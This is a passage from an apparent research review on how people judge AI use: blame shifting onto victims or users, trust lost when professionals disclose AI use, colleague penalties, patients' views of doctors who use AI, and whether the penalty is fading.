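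How often blame shifts to the victim or user depends on how much of the AI's share one expects the company to take. When the AI was removed, the victim or user took on some of its share in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. But this would happen even if everyone's share grew in proportion. The victim or user got more than a proportional share in 27% of these answers. Some of those changes may be noise, since people asked to divide blame twice often give slightly different answers, and no group repeated the task with the AI still included.

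Still, the result gives some experimental support to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, where blame that belongs elsewhere falls on the nearest person. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full compensation from any one careless company or user. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

### People who admit to using AI

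People who comply with legal duties to disclose AI use may lose others' trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosure always reduced trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

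Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Suppose a client's trust in a designer falls by 20% after disclosure and 30% after exposure. Hiding the use of AI then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below two in three. A disclosure rule without enforcement therefore mostly penalises people who obey it, and Schilke and Reimann draw much the same conclusion.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. They showed 94 people a letter from a managing director dismissing a warehouse worker. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted it trusted the director almost half a standard deviation less. The analysis suggests that people first see the AI use as abnormal, and then see the director as less committed to the job and less authentic. A dismissal letter is an extreme case, though, because people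 expect managers to write it themselves.

Lower trust can be useful if it makes people check. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), news readers who got a detailed account of how a publisher had used AI trusted the article less and subscribed less often, but they also checked its sources the most. Readers who got a one-line notice trusted the article about as much as those who got no notice, and still checked somewhat more. The extra checking was sensible if AI-written news contains more errors. A short notice may be the best compromise for a publisher, as long as readers keep noticing it.

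### Colleagues

Employees correctly expect their colleagues to think less of them for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), which covers four experiments with 4,439 people, shows that others rated AI users as less competent and less motivated. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), shows that people rated AI users as lazier than employees who got help from another source. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves chose AI users less often.

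Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, found that reviewers of identical computer code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

People who expect to be judged for using AI may turn down good advice from it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when the person evaluating them could see that they used it. When the workers evaluated others, they sometimes ranked a less accurate worker above one who was ten percentage points more accurate but relied more on AI. That could be rational if they wanted to know how good the worker was without AI, but it is a poor way to choose a radiologist who will always have the software.

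Radiologists could therefore lose their colleagues' respect if they rely on AI and be found liable if they ignore it. Employers can probably reduce the loss of respect. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed AI use, although the work was equally good. The company's culture seemed to affect the size of this penalty.

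### Patients

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports an experiment on how the public sees doctors who use AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), notes that earlier work found lower ratings of such doctors' competence.

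In November 2025 the follow-up showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for family doctors, who were described either as using AI for diagnosis and therapy or as never using it. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. They were also less willing to follow their treatment plans, which is more worrying, because a patient who stops taking a necessary drug may come to more harm than the AI would have caused.

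The comparison probably exaggerates the penalty. An advertisement that says "We never use AI" appeals to people who dislike AI, and few patients will see one now that most American physicians use AI in some way. Participants also knew nothing else about the doctors. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients mostly said that AI use would not change their opinion of their own doctor, and some thought it would improve their opinion. People may not predict their own reactions well, but years of good care plausibly matter more to patients than a brief statement about AI use.

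### Is the penalty shrinking?

Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may fade as AI becomes normal, because they believe it starts with people finding AI use abnormal. The hiring result fits this, since the people who held AI use against candidates were non-users. But in the 13 earlier experiments, even people who used AI often trusted others less for disclosing it. In the 2026 experiment with family doctors, the penalty was larger among participants under 45, who are probably more used to AI. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

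The two experiments on patients can't show a trend, because the first compared doctors who used AI with doctors whose advertisements didn't mention it, and the second compared them with doctors who said they never used it. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat one experiment unchanged every year or two, as Tacconelli and colleagues did with mock jurors. The penalty clearly still existed in late 2025, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it is growing or shrinking.

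### When the user is disabled

The 2026 experiment varied the doctors' age, gender and race but not whether they had a disability, so it can't show whether patients would judge a disabled doctor's use of AI differently. There is some reason to expect a smaller penalty for disabled users. If colleagues think someone uses AI because she is lazy, learning that she has dyslexia gives them a better explanation. In the 2016 experiment, people were also more accepting of a head-worn device when they knew its user was disabled.

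A writer who uses AI because of dyslexia would have to reveal the dyslexia before colleagues could take it into account, and those who then stop thinking her lazy may start to doubt her ability. Researchers could test this by showing people the same report and varying whether they are told that its writer has dyslexia and that she used AI. They should ask about effort and competence separately, because knowing about the dyslexia could raise the effort rating and lower the competence rating.

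Reif and colleagues found that people judged help from AI more harshly than help from other sources. A dyslexic employee might therefore lose less respect by using a human proofreader, although that would cost more and take longer.
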